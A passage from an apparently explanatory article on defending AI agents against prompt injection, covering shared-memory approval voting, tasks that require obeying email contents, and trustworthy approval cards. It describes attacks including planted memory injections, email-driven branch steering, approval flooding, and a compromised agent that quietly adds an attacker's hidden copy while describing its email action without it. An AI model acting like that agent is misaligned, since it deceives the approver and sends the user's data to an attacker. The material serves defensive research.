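PerMIT can also share memory between users, so that an entry approved by enough people needs no further approval. In the researchers' example, ten approvals are enough, the attacker controls at most two accounts, and each honest reviewer catches a harmful entry 60% of the time. The chance that the other eight reviewers all miss it is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. If a reviewer disputes the entry, it can still win a vote of up to 31 people. This adds about 0.83%, so a harmful entry gets through in at most 0.9% of attempts. The risk rises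 if reviewers make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might well do. In a test with communities of agents, none of 12 planted injections gained enough approvals.

### "Do what this email says"

In the cases so far, the user didn't mean to give the attacker's text any authority. Some requests do so openly. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to find an email from the boss and "do whatever it says to do". As with the to-do list described earlier, the planner can't choose the steps without reading the data that contains them. There are three ways to proceed:

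| Choice | What happens to the guarantee |
|---|---|
| The plan permits any action the email might request | CFI holds, but excludes very little |
| The planner reads the email first | P = Plan(t, u), so the email's writer helps to write the plan |
| The user reads the email and confirms the steps | those steps become part of t, and the user has to judge them |

The first choice is safer with a short list of permitted actions, like the fixed one in FIDES. With five kinds of action and at most three steps, the plan permits 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sequences. The email's writer still picks one of them, so this is branch steering with many branches. Every action on the list has to be acceptable no matter who sent the email.

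Trusting any email from the boss's address is a form of the second choice. Even if the address is genuine, the boss may have forwarded or quoted a stranger, and the planner would read the stranger's words too.

Chow and colleagues call tasks like this "Replan-Needed". The table lists their three categories with the shares from the WebArena analysis mentioned earlier. That analysis assumes that each website offers a complete and trusted set of documented operations.

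| Category | Example | Share of WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | add the highest-rated headphones under $200 to the cart | 81% |
| Safe with Influence | summarise product reviews | 19% |
| Replan-Needed | complete every action item in incoming emails | none |

The third figure probably reflects how people write benchmarks. A task is easier to grade if the request states exactly what the agent should do, but an office worker might ask an assistant every day to deal with whatever has come in. Other tests suggest that planning in advance excludes more tasks than these shares imply. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments, most failures on benign tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data, for instance when a result showed that another step was needed. Jiang and colleagues also cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks, on which the tested versions of CaMeL completed no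 tasks. These failures include tasks where the data contained no instructions, only facts that the planner hadn't foreseen.

### What an approval has to show

Asking the user is the remaining option for such tasks, and for untrusted values in memory. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a meaningful approval. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must apply to exactly the action that then runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat fails the first condition if the agent can also write there. A button under the agent's own description of its action fails the second, because the user approves the description, which may not match the action that runs.

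In their example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss. The compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address and describes the action accurately but omits the copy. The researchers showed this description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved it. All 15 refused when the researchers then showed them a card listing both recipients, which trusted software had generated from the actual call.

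The researchers built a gateway called ASU that works this way. It runs on a separate machine, generates the card from the call, has the user's phone sign a hash of the call, and executes only that call.

| Test | Agent's own description | Card generated from the call |
|---|---|---|
| Forged descriptions that fooled a simulated approver | 54% | 3% |
| Attacks that 15 language models caught | 30% | 98% |

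With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a leftover placeholder in the test material. Attacks that sent many requests in quick succession still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. Using a second device instead of a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine made no measurable difference.

The approvers in these experiments were all language models or scripts that imitate a person, and Kodathala and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of how often people catch attacks. The results show that an accurate card gives an approver the necessary information, but not whether an office worker would read it on the tenth prompt of the morning.

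The researchers also audited ten systems for running agents. In four of the eight where they could measure it, the action could change after the user approved it. None of the seven systems they tested for flooding limited the number of requests within a run. A fixed plan helps with both problems because the interpreter has the exact call before it asks for approval, and a plan without loops can trigger only as many requests as it has calls.

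Even an accurate card may not expose a forged task. Kodathala and colleagues' simulated approver compares the card with the task it was given. If that task includes the fraudster's pasted prompt, the card and the task show the same false account number. An approver would do better to compare the card with what the user typed, which PerMIT displays beside each value.

In the pasted-prompt example, no card would appear, because the policy accepts the account as trusted and the software requests approval only when a policy requires it. The firm could prevent this by requiring approval for any account that isn't among the saved payees, whatever its label. The card could then show a warning that the number differs from the one on file for Acme. A busy user is more likely to notice that warning than an unfamiliar account number.
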